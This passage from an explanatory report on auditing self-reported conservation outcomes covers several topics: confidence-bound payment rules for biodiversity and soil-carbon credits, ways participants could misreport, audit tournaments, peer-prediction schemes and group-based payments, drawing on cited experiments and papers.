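Most of the reduction in checks for the error rate comes from the better interval, since the second and third methods both sample uniformly. Choosing the records more carefully reduces the number of checks by a further 26 per cent for the error rate and 36 per cent for diversity. If an expert checked one record a minute, 1,625 checks would take 27 hours, while checking all the records would take 557 hours.

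Accuracy to within 5 per cent may not be enough for a scheme that pays for each percentage point of improvement. Suppose diversity rises from 5 to 5.5 and the audits in both years have a 5 per cent margin. The first score could be as high as 5.25 and the second as low as 5.23, so the audits cannot confirm any gain. Halving both margins would confirm a gain of at least 4.6 per cent but require roughly four times as many checks, or about 6,500 a year.

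### A cheaper audit with a weaker guarantee

Lin and colleagues also tested a Bayesian version, which uses a statistical model of how errors vary between species and camera stations. After every 25 checks, it uses the model to fill in the unchecked labels 400 times and calculates a diversity score each time. The interval is the range that contains most of these scores.

This version needed a median of 250 checks to estimate diversity to within 5 per cent. When the audit stopped, the interval contained the true score in 96 of 100 simulations. But only 71 simulations had an interval that contained the true score at every point where the auditor could have looked.

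The cheaper version is therefore reasonable if the programme fixes the stopping rule in advance and requires the auditor to follow it. It is unsafe if the participant, or an auditor who wants to please the participant, can decide when to stop. Its accuracy also depends on the model, and a dishonest participant might produce errors that do not fit the model.

### If the participant is dishonest

The guarantee for the stricter intervals holds for any set of submitted labels, including one chosen to deceive. If the programme bases payment on the lower end of the diversity interval, the chance of paying for more diversity than the records contain is at most 2.25 per cent. The guarantee requires the participant to submit all the labels before the auditor draws any records, and the experts to identify the animals correctly and report what they find. The experts therefore need the same safeguards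 as the auditors in the Gujarat trial.

A dishonest participant may still be able to make the audit more expensive, for example by spreading false labels thinly across many species and stations so that early checks reveal little about where the others are. Lin and colleagues did not test this, but they did test what happens when the auditor's predictions are misleading. The table shows the median number of checks needed to estimate the error rate.

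| Auditor's predictions | More checks where corrections seem to matter most | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 603 | 814 |
| Ranking of groups reversed for the first 100 checks | 1,085 | 924 |
| Ranking reversed throughout | 4,441 | 1,775 |

When the ranking was reversed throughout, 35 of the 100 targeted audits had not reached the required accuracy after 5,000 checks. The researchers distorted the predictions directly, so the test shows how much misleading predictions could slow an audit but not how easily a participant could cause them. A programme could limit the damage by switching to uniform sampling if the interval narrows too slowly. Basing payment on the lower end of the interval also helps, because a participant who confuses the auditor then receives less.

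The number of species needs a different kind of check, because one false record can add a species. On a site with 50 species, that would be a 2 per cent increase, potentially worth 2,000 certificates on 1,000 hectares. A random sample would probably miss a single false record, but the auditor can ask the participant for the best photograph of each species, since one genuine photograph proves that the species was there. Plan Vivo counts only species that its experts have confirmed.

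### Real photographs that give a false picture

Having experts check the species labels cannot show whether the photographs fairly represent the site. The experts will correctly identify the animals even if a participant put out bait, moved a camera to a waterhole, or took the photographs on someone else's land.

Plan Vivo requires every record to include its location, time and a code that identifies the device, and it compares these details with the sampling plan. A participant who moves a camera is therefore more likely to be caught, unless they can also falsify the details. But the rules let surveyors place a camera up to 100 metres from the chosen point to avoid obstacles, an area of more than 3 hectares that might include a well-used trail or a pool. The programme could compare the results with those from a few of its own cameras at random points.

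Participants can also raise the score by leaving out genuine photographs. Suppose a site's cameras take 800 photographs of zebras, 100 of giraffes and 100 of lions, which gives a diversity score of 1.9. If the participant deletes 600 of the zebra photographs, the score rises to 2.8. Every remaining label is correct, so an audit of the labels will confirm the higher score.

Cameras that number their files in sequence, or upload them directly to the programme, would make deletions easier to detect. The programme could then count each missing photograph as one of the site's most common species, just as US rules require power plants to fill long gaps in their emissions data with high values.

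Projects can also select results more subtly, by choosing what to measure. Yu, Fassnacht and colleagues argue in *From Scalable Biodiversity Measurement to Credible Biodiversity Metrics* that when many measures are permitted, firms can pick the ones that make them look best. Plan Vivo fixes the five measures, but projects on land record at least four groups of species and can choose at least two of them. A review panel must approve the choice. Projects can also save up their gains and decide when to issue certificates, which lets them wait for a good year.

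### Paying on the lower end of an estimate

Even honest samples leave some uncertainty, and the payment rule determines who bears its cost. Suppose a programme pays a landowner b for each unit of some outcome, which she estimates by averaging n samples. Each sample costs her k, and the samples vary with a standard deviation of s. To guard against overpaying, the programme pays on a lower confidence bound, which is her average minus z × s ÷ √n. A larger z makes the rule more cautious. If the true average is μ, she can expect to keep

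b(μ − z s/√n) − k n.

Each extra sample narrows the margin by less than the one before. She stops when the next one would add only as much to her payment as it costs:

b z s ÷ (2n^(3/2)) = k, so n = (b z s ÷ 2k)^(2/3).

With b = 100, z = 1.645 (a one-sided 95 per cent bound), s = 20 and k = 10, she takes about 30 samples.

| Samples | Payment lost to the margin | Cost of sampling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
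| 10 | 1,040 | 100 | 1,140 |
| 30 | 601 | 300 | 901 |
| 100 | 329 | 1,000 | 1,329 |

If the programme paid on the plain average, she would take as few samples as the rules allowed, because extra samples would not raise her expected payment. *A Julia package for farm-scale soil carbon auditing* (2018) applies the same trade-off to soil. It describes software that searches for the sampling plan with the highest expected profit for the farmer, instead of the most precise one.

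Paying on a lower bound rewards precision, but the landowner can still profit from misreporting. If she adds one unit to every sample, the margin stays the same and she gains 100. She can gain much more by taking 60 samples and submitting only the highest 30. If the samples follow a normal distribution, this raises her average by about 16 units and makes the samples look less variable, which narrows the margin. Her payment rises by about 1,830, while the extra samples cost 300.

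The programme therefore has to fix the number and location of the samples in advance and count all of them. If it lets the landowner stop early, it needs a bound that is valid at any stopping time, because she could stop when the results happen to favour her.

### Plan Vivo's confidence rule

In years 2 to 5, Plan Vivo ignores a change that falls within the 95 per cent confidence interval and counts the whole of any change that falls outside it. If a site has gained 10 per cent, the project receives nothing for the gain when the margin of error is 11 points, but 10 certificates per hectare when it is 9 points. Using the lower bound of the interval would credit only one point in the second case, so a small change in the margin would have much less effect on the award.

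The rule also gives conservation projects a reason to prefer imprecise data. They lose certificates only if Plan Vivo can confirm a decline, so a wide interval may hide a real loss. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that audits in general provide little evidence if the measurements are very noisy. Plan Vivo limits the problem by setting minimum sampling requirements. It could also pay projects based on a lower bound, so that poor data would reduce their payment.

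### The burden on small landowners

Sampling costs are a particular problem for small participants. Fajardo, Pozza and colleagues (2023) describe soil sampling as a significant cost of soil carbon programmes and expect less variable samples to increase farmers' profits. The table shows the lower-bound rule applied to three landowners with a true average of 50 units. They differ only in how much they earn per unit, for example because they own different amounts of land.

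| Payment per unit | Samples chosen | Payment lost to the margin | Cost of sampling | Share of the full payment lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 134 | 60 | 39% |
| 100 | 30 | 601 | 300 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 139 | 2,790 | 1,390 | 8% |

Uncertainty reduces the smallest landowner's payment by 39 per cent and the largest landowner's by 8 per cent. The true gap may be wider, because if the programme has to estimate the variation from only six samples, the interval should use a multiplier of about 2. But large sites may be more varied and need more samples than the table indicates.

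Expert checks of wildlife records create a similar burden, because the number needed depends more on the pattern of errors than on the number of records. The 603 checks in Kenya covered less than 2 per cent of the records. If a small site with 3,000 records needed as many checks, experts would have to check a fifth of its records.

Small landowners could share the cost by joining together. If ten landowners who each earn 10 per unit measured their land as one site, and the combined site varied no more than each holding, uncertainty would cost them about 900 in total instead of 1,940. But if they split the payment equally, a landowner who improved her own land would receive only a tenth of the extra money.

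The programme could instead pay for the samples and choose the sampling points itself. This would relieve small landowners of the cost and make selective sampling harder. But 30 samples would cost 300 on a site whose full payment is only 500, so the programme would have to decide whether such precision was worth the money.

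## Checking participants against one another: audit tournaments and peer comparison

A principal that compares participants with one another can better choose whom to audit, and may need fewer audits. This matters most where audits are scarce. Ontario's environment ministry could afford about 5,000 inspections a year for at least 125,000 sites, according to *Improving Audit Mechanisms for Environmental Information Disclosure Programs* (Oestreich, 2012). If it chose sites at random, each faced at most a 4 per cent chance of inspection, so a lie worth $10,000 would be profitable unless a firm that was caught lost at least $250,000.

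### Auditing past offenders more often

Winston Harrington (1988) wanted to explain why US firms mostly obeyed pollution rules although inspections were rare and fines small. In his model, the regulator divides firms into a lenient group and a strict group, and it inspects the strict group more often and fines it more heavily. A firm in the lenient group that is caught breaking the rules moves to the strict group and can return only after an inspection finds it following the rules.

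Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on 114 students. The table applies the numbers from their experiment to a participant who gains 200 a year by lying.

| | Lenient group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rate | 20% | 50% |
| Fine if caught | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine for a lie | 10 | 150 |

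With a single group and a fine of 300, the agency would have to audit two thirds of claims to deter this lie. In the strict group, auditing half is enough, because a liar also loses the chance to leave. An honest participant who is audited there has a 90 per cent chance of returning to the lenient group. Suppose participants value next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's. Someone who always lies in the strict group can expect fines worth 1,500 over time. Someone who is honest there and lies only after returning to the lenient group can expect to lose about 880 in fines and forgone gains.

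The students responded in the direction the model predicted, but less sharply. In this version of the experiment, they broke the rules 89 per cent of the time in the lenient group and 37 per cent in the strict group. When an honest student's chance of returning after an inspection was only 10 per cent, violations in the strict group rose to 49 per cent, whereas the model predicted a jump from zero to 100 per cent.

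The scheme tolerates lying in the lenient group, so participants who behave as the model predicts are honest only about 31 per cent of the time. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen 2001) shows that sorting people this way has no advantage if the agency wants everyone to be honest all the time. Unless audits burden honest people too, someone who never lies loses nothing by moving to the strict group, so the threat of a move cannot deter the first lie.

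Friesen also found a cheaper way to achieve partial honesty. The agency never audits the lenient group. It moves people from that group into the strict group at random, but still releases them only after an audit finds them honest. The table compares the options for a lie worth 200 and a maximum fine of 300.

| Scheme | Share of honest reports | Audits per participant per year |
|---|---|---|
| One audit rate of 29% for everyone | 0% | 0.29 |
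| Two groups, as in the experiment | 31% | 0.29 |
| Auditing the same 30% of people every year at a rate of two thirds | 30% | 0.20 |
| Friesen's scheme, with a strict-group audit rate of one third | 30% | 0.10 |

The version in Cason and Gangadharan's experiment needs more audits than permanently singling out 30 per cent of participants, partly because they chose numbers to give students clear incentives rather than to minimise audits. Friesen's version needs half as many audits as permanently singling out that share, because the prospect of release from the singled-out group helps to keep people honest.

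Regulators target past offenders. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of US paper mills in which mills were inspected more often for one or two quarters after they were caught in violation. In *The Clean Air Act Watch List*, Evans (2016) studied plants that the US Environmental Protection Agency had listed for special attention. Listing reduced the probability of a violation by 10 to 15 percentage points, and publishing the list reduced it by 15 to 23 points. Publicity may therefore deter firms at least as much as closer scrutiny does. High compliance may also arise because agencies tolerate some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere, as in the model in *Regulatory dealing*.

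### Auditing the reports that stand out

An audit tournament compares this year's reports with one another instead of using past records. The agency needs a rough independent estimate of each participant's result, for example from satellite images. It ranks participants by the gap between report and estimate, then audits those with the largest gaps. Suppose the agency can audit two of these five landowners.

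| Landowner | True tonnes | Claim | Satellite estimate | Gap | Audited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 45 | −5 | No |
| B | 60 | 60 | 52 | 8 | Yes |
| C | 50 | 70 | 47 | 23 | Yes |
| D | 80 | 80 | 77 | 3 | No |
| E | 30 | 40 | 36 | 4 | No |

The audits catch C but miss E, whose estimate happened to be too high. The agency also audits B, who is honest and passes. It uses the estimates only to choose whom to audit, so when one is wrong, an honest landowner may lose some time but no money.

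*Regulatory enforcement with competitive endogenous audit mechanisms* (Gilpatric, Vossler and McKee, 2011) develops and tests this rule for firms that report their own pollution. It also tests a "yardstick" rule, under which a firm's chance of being audited depends on how far its report falls below the average of the others. According to an earlier summary of this work, *Environmental compliance through endogenous audit mechanisms* (Gilpatric, McKee and Vossler, 2009), either rule can produce high compliance even when audits are so rare that random selection would produce none. A firm that lies while others are honest stands out and is likely to be audited.

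Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014), in *Regulatory Performance of Audit Tournaments and Compliance Observability*, compared an audit tournament with random audits in an experiment with 120 students. The students worked in groups of five for 25 rounds, and under both systems the computer inspected two members of each group in every round. Each student chose an output and paid 0.70 for every unit reported. A student caught hiding x units paid a fine of x²/40 + 0.7x.

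Under random audits, a student gains by hiding more until the extra expected fine equals the 0.70 saved:

0.4 × (x/20 + 0.7) = 0.7, so x = 21.

In the tournament, the computer's estimate of output could be wrong by up to 17 units either way. Hiding one more unit therefore also raised the chance of an inspection by 1/34, or about 3 percentage points:

0.4 × (x/20 + 0.7) + (x²/40 + 0.7x)/34 = 0.7, so x ≈ 8.9.

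| | Random audits | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted units hidden | 21 | 8.9 |
| Average units hidden | 15 | 4 |
| Average in the last five rounds | 19 | 4 |
| Students hiding something in an average round | 80% | 74% |

Under the tournament, participants told much smaller lies but lied almost as often. Hiding a single unit saved 0.70 and risked a fine of only about 0.73, so small lies were still profitable. A minimum fine for any misreport would deter more small lies, but it would also punish small honest errors.

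In *Competitive vs. Random Audit Mechanisms in Environmental Regulation*, Goeschl, Oestreich and Soldà (2021) studied 131 participants in groups of three, with one member of each group audited. They found more disclosure under competitive audits than under random ones. They report that the 2011 experiments also found this for the same auditing resources.

Competition may not be essential to this result. *Using competition to stimulate regulatory compliance* (Gilpatric, Vossler and Liu, 2015) studies a tournament in which participants compete to avoid future audits. In experiments Vossler presented at a 2011 workshop, such a tournament produced the same disclosure rates as a fixed standard, according to EPA's *Benefits of Environmental Information Disclosure* (2011). A fixed standard is easier for participants to understand, but the agency has to know in advance what a normal report looks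 like.

These experiments used students, and the field studies above concern polluters who face fines rather than participants paid for results. Earnhart and Friesen (2021), in *Use of competitive endogenous audit mechanisms by federal and state inspectors*, study working environmental inspectors' use of competitive audits.

### Paying neighbours for matching reports

Peer prediction makes a participant's pay depend on how well their report agrees with another participant's. It can work without audits because a participant's result helps predict what others will report.

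Suppose two neighbouring plots are each equally likely to be good or bad, with an 80 per cent chance that they match. The agency pays 300 for a good result and adds a bonus of 600 if the neighbours' reports agree. The table shows the average payment to an owner whose plot is bad.

| Her report | If her neighbour is honest | If her neighbour always reports "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | 480 | 0 |
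| "Good" | 420 | 900 |

If her neighbour is honest, an owner does better by telling the truth. If her plot is good, she earns 780 by reporting honestly and 120 by falsely reporting "bad". Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium. But always reporting "good" is also an equilibrium, and it pays each owner 900, compared with an average of 630 for honesty.

The bonus is also expensive. Honesty raises the chance of a match by only 60 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 500 to offset the 300 an owner gains from a false "good". A bonus of 600 costs the agency an average of 480 per owner. The agency could recover this by charging every owner 480 to join, but an honest owner would still miss the bonus one year in five, when her neighbour's plot differs from hers.

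If one result is more common than the other, the bonuses may need to differ. Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, give the example of customers reviewing a plumber who probably does good work. Their scheme pays $1.54 when two positive reviews match and $2.62 when two negative ones do. A satisfied customer thinks there is an 87 per cent chance that another customer is satisfied, while a dissatisfied customer puts the chance at 39 per cent. With these payments, either customer expects to earn about $1 more by being honest, provided the other review is honest.

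Jurca and Faltings counter collusion by comparing each report with at least four others. Honest reports about the same plumber, for example, will sometimes differ because even a good plumber sometimes does a bad job, so perfect agreement is suspicious. Their scheme can therefore pay more when exactly one of the other reports differs from the rest than when they all match, which makes honesty more profitable than everyone giving the same answer. Colluders who can coordinate could have one member dissent, so the payments must also guard against more complicated plans. No payment rule of this kind works if one person controls every report.

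### Using disagreement to choose audits

The agency can avoid paying the bonus by using disagreements only to decide whom to audit. Suppose 100 landowners each receive 300 for a good plot and nothing for a bad one, and a caught liar loses 600. With random audits alone, the agency must audit half of all claims of "good" to deter lying, which is about 25 audits if everyone is honest and half the plots are good.

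The agency could instead compare each claim of "good" with the report from a neighbouring plot, and audit the claim if the neighbour reports "bad". If the neighbour is honest, a false "good" has an 80 per cent chance of triggering an audit. The expected loss is 480, more than the 300 gained. Honest neighbours disagree one time in five, so the agency needs about 10 audits.

This rule fails if everyone reports "good", because no reports disagree. A few random audits can fix the problem if the agency also promises to audit everyone as soon as it finds a lie. If half the plots are bad, three random audits in separate parts of the district have a seven in eight chance of finding a false claim. Each liar would then expect to lose at least 525. The agency would normally carry out about 13 audits instead of 25, but it would have to be able to pay for 100. It would also need to allow for honest mistakes,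 because otherwise one misread tape could trigger an audit of the whole district.

Two neighbours might still collude while everyone else is honest. The agency can make this harder by waiting until all the reports are in, then choosing the comparison plot at random from five neighbours. A liar with one accomplice among the five would face a 64 per cent chance of an audit and an expected loss of 384. With two accomplices, the expected loss falls to 288 and lying becomes profitable again. The agency would then need a larger fine or more neighbours to choose from.

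### Pooling data that participants could invent

Sometimes participants want accurate data for themselves and could save money by sharing it. Suppose ten farmers each want to know the average carbon content of the same type of soil. Samples vary with a standard deviation of 20 and cost 1 each, and each farmer counts the squared error of the estimate as a cost. A farmer working alone would take 20 samples, for a total cost of 40. If the ten shared their data, they would do best with about six samples per farmer, for a total cost of under 13 each.

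But if the other nine take their samples, the tenth can take none and use theirs, which brings her cost to only 7. Requiring a minimum contribution does not help, because she can make up six numbers, submit them and leave them out of her own calculation. The other farmers would unknowingly use the false data.

Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, remove this gain by making the quality of the data each farmer receives depend on what she submits. The mechanism works in four steps:

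1. Each farmer submits her data before seeing anyone else's.
2. The mechanism divides the other farmers' data into two parts.
3. It gives her one part unchanged and adds random noise to the other. The noise grows with the difference between her data and the unchanged part.
4. She combines her own samples with both parts, giving less weight to the noisy one.

Invented numbers will usually differ more from the other farmers' data than real samples would, so the farmer who submits them receives worse data in return. A more careful cheat might take two real samples and generate four plausible ones around them, but her submission would still tend to differ more, because the average of two samples has a standard deviation of 14, compared with 8 for the average of six. Chen and colleagues prove that collecting enough data and submitting it honestly is an equilibrium, in which the total cost of errors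 and sampling is at most twice the lowest possible.

The method depends on each farmer wanting an accurate estimate. A landowner paid per tonne wants a high estimate, and noisier data would be a weak penalty for her. The method therefore suits shared research better than claims for payment.

The principal can use money to reward surveyors who have no use for the data. Chen, Ghavidel and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Estimation in the Presence of Strategic Data Sources*, consider several people measuring the same quantity when nobody knows the true value. A flat fee gives them no reason to take care, and a fee based on the accuracy they claim encourages them to exaggerate it. The paper derives payments under which careful measurement and honest reporting are an equilibrium, and which on average just cover the cost of the work. These payments do not account for bribes from a landowner,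 which would give a surveyor a further reason to lie.

### One payment for a whole group

The principal can also measure the group's combined result instead of asking for individual reports. Kathleen Segerson (1988) proposed this for pollution from many scattered sources, such as fertiliser running off farms into a river. A regulator can measure the pollution in the river, but measuring each farm's runoff is expensive.

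Suppose ten farms drain into one river, and each kilogram of phosphorus kept out is worth 100 to the public. If the farms shared that 100 equally, each would earn 10 for a kilogram it kept out. Segerson's solution is to change every farm's payment by the full 100 for each kilogram change in the total. If cutting e kilograms costs a farm e²/2, each farm then cuts 100 kilograms instead of 10, for a total of 1,000.

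Paying each of ten farms the full value of the total reduction would cost ten times what the reduction was worth. The agency can avoid this by paying each farm 100 for every kilogram of the total above 900. Each farm then receives 10,000 and spends 5,000 on the work, and the agency pays 100,000, which is what the reduction is worth.

This removes the individual reports that farmers could falsify, but it exposes farmers to the weather and to their neighbours' decisions. If a storm washes an extra 50 kilograms into the river, every farm loses its whole profit of 5,000. If one farm does nothing, the total falls to 900 and the other nine receive nothing for their work.

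Tampering with the river gauge also becomes more profitable for the group. A false reduction of 50 kilograms would bring the ten farms 50,000 in total, ten times what they would earn if the agency paid for each kilogram only once. But the agency has only one gauge to guard, and can afford to seal it and install a second.

Farmers who can make binding agreements may distort the result even without tampering. Together they earn 1,000 for each extra kilogram they keep out of the river, but each kilogram kept out is worth only 100, so they would spend far more on reductions than the reductions are worth. The agency could limit this by capping the total reduction it pays for.

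### Collusion, unusual sites and small groups

Collusion does less damage to a tournament than to peer prediction. If all five landowners exaggerate by the same amount, the agency can no longer use the ranking to identify liars, but it still audits two of the five, in effect at random. Each landowner can also gain by exaggerating a little less than the others, which makes the agreement hard to maintain. Goeschl and colleagues note that participants who know more about one another may collude more easily. But in their experiment, letting participants see one another's activity did not undo the advantage of competitive audits, and it brought actual activity closer to the social optimum.

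Honest participants with unusual sites are a harder problem. A meadow fed by a spring may stay in good condition when drought has damaged every field around it. Its owner may face an audit every dry year in a tournament, and would repeatedly lose her bonus under peer prediction. Cason and colleagues suggest grouping similar firms by industry and region. An agency could compare wet meadows only with wet meadows, and record the spring after the first audit so that later comparisons allow for it. It should also pay for the audits, so that the owner isn't charged for having an unusual field.

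Narrower groups are smaller, but this reduces precision only slightly. Suppose honest results in a group vary with a standard deviation of 10. The gap between one result and the average of four others then has a standard deviation of 11.2, compared with 10.2 for the average of 25 others. Collusion is a greater danger, because five neighbours can coordinate false reports more easily than 26 can. With only two participants, a disagreement also doesn't show which of them is wrong.

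A programme with few participants can therefore use comparisons to choose some of its audits and select the rest at random. If it can afford to audit two of five landowners, it might audit the one with the largest gap and pick another at random from the remaining four. Every landowner then has at least a one in four chance of being audited, however well the reports agree. The random audits also reveal errors that comparison cannot detect, such as a satellite estimate that is too high for every site or an exaggeration that all five landowners share.
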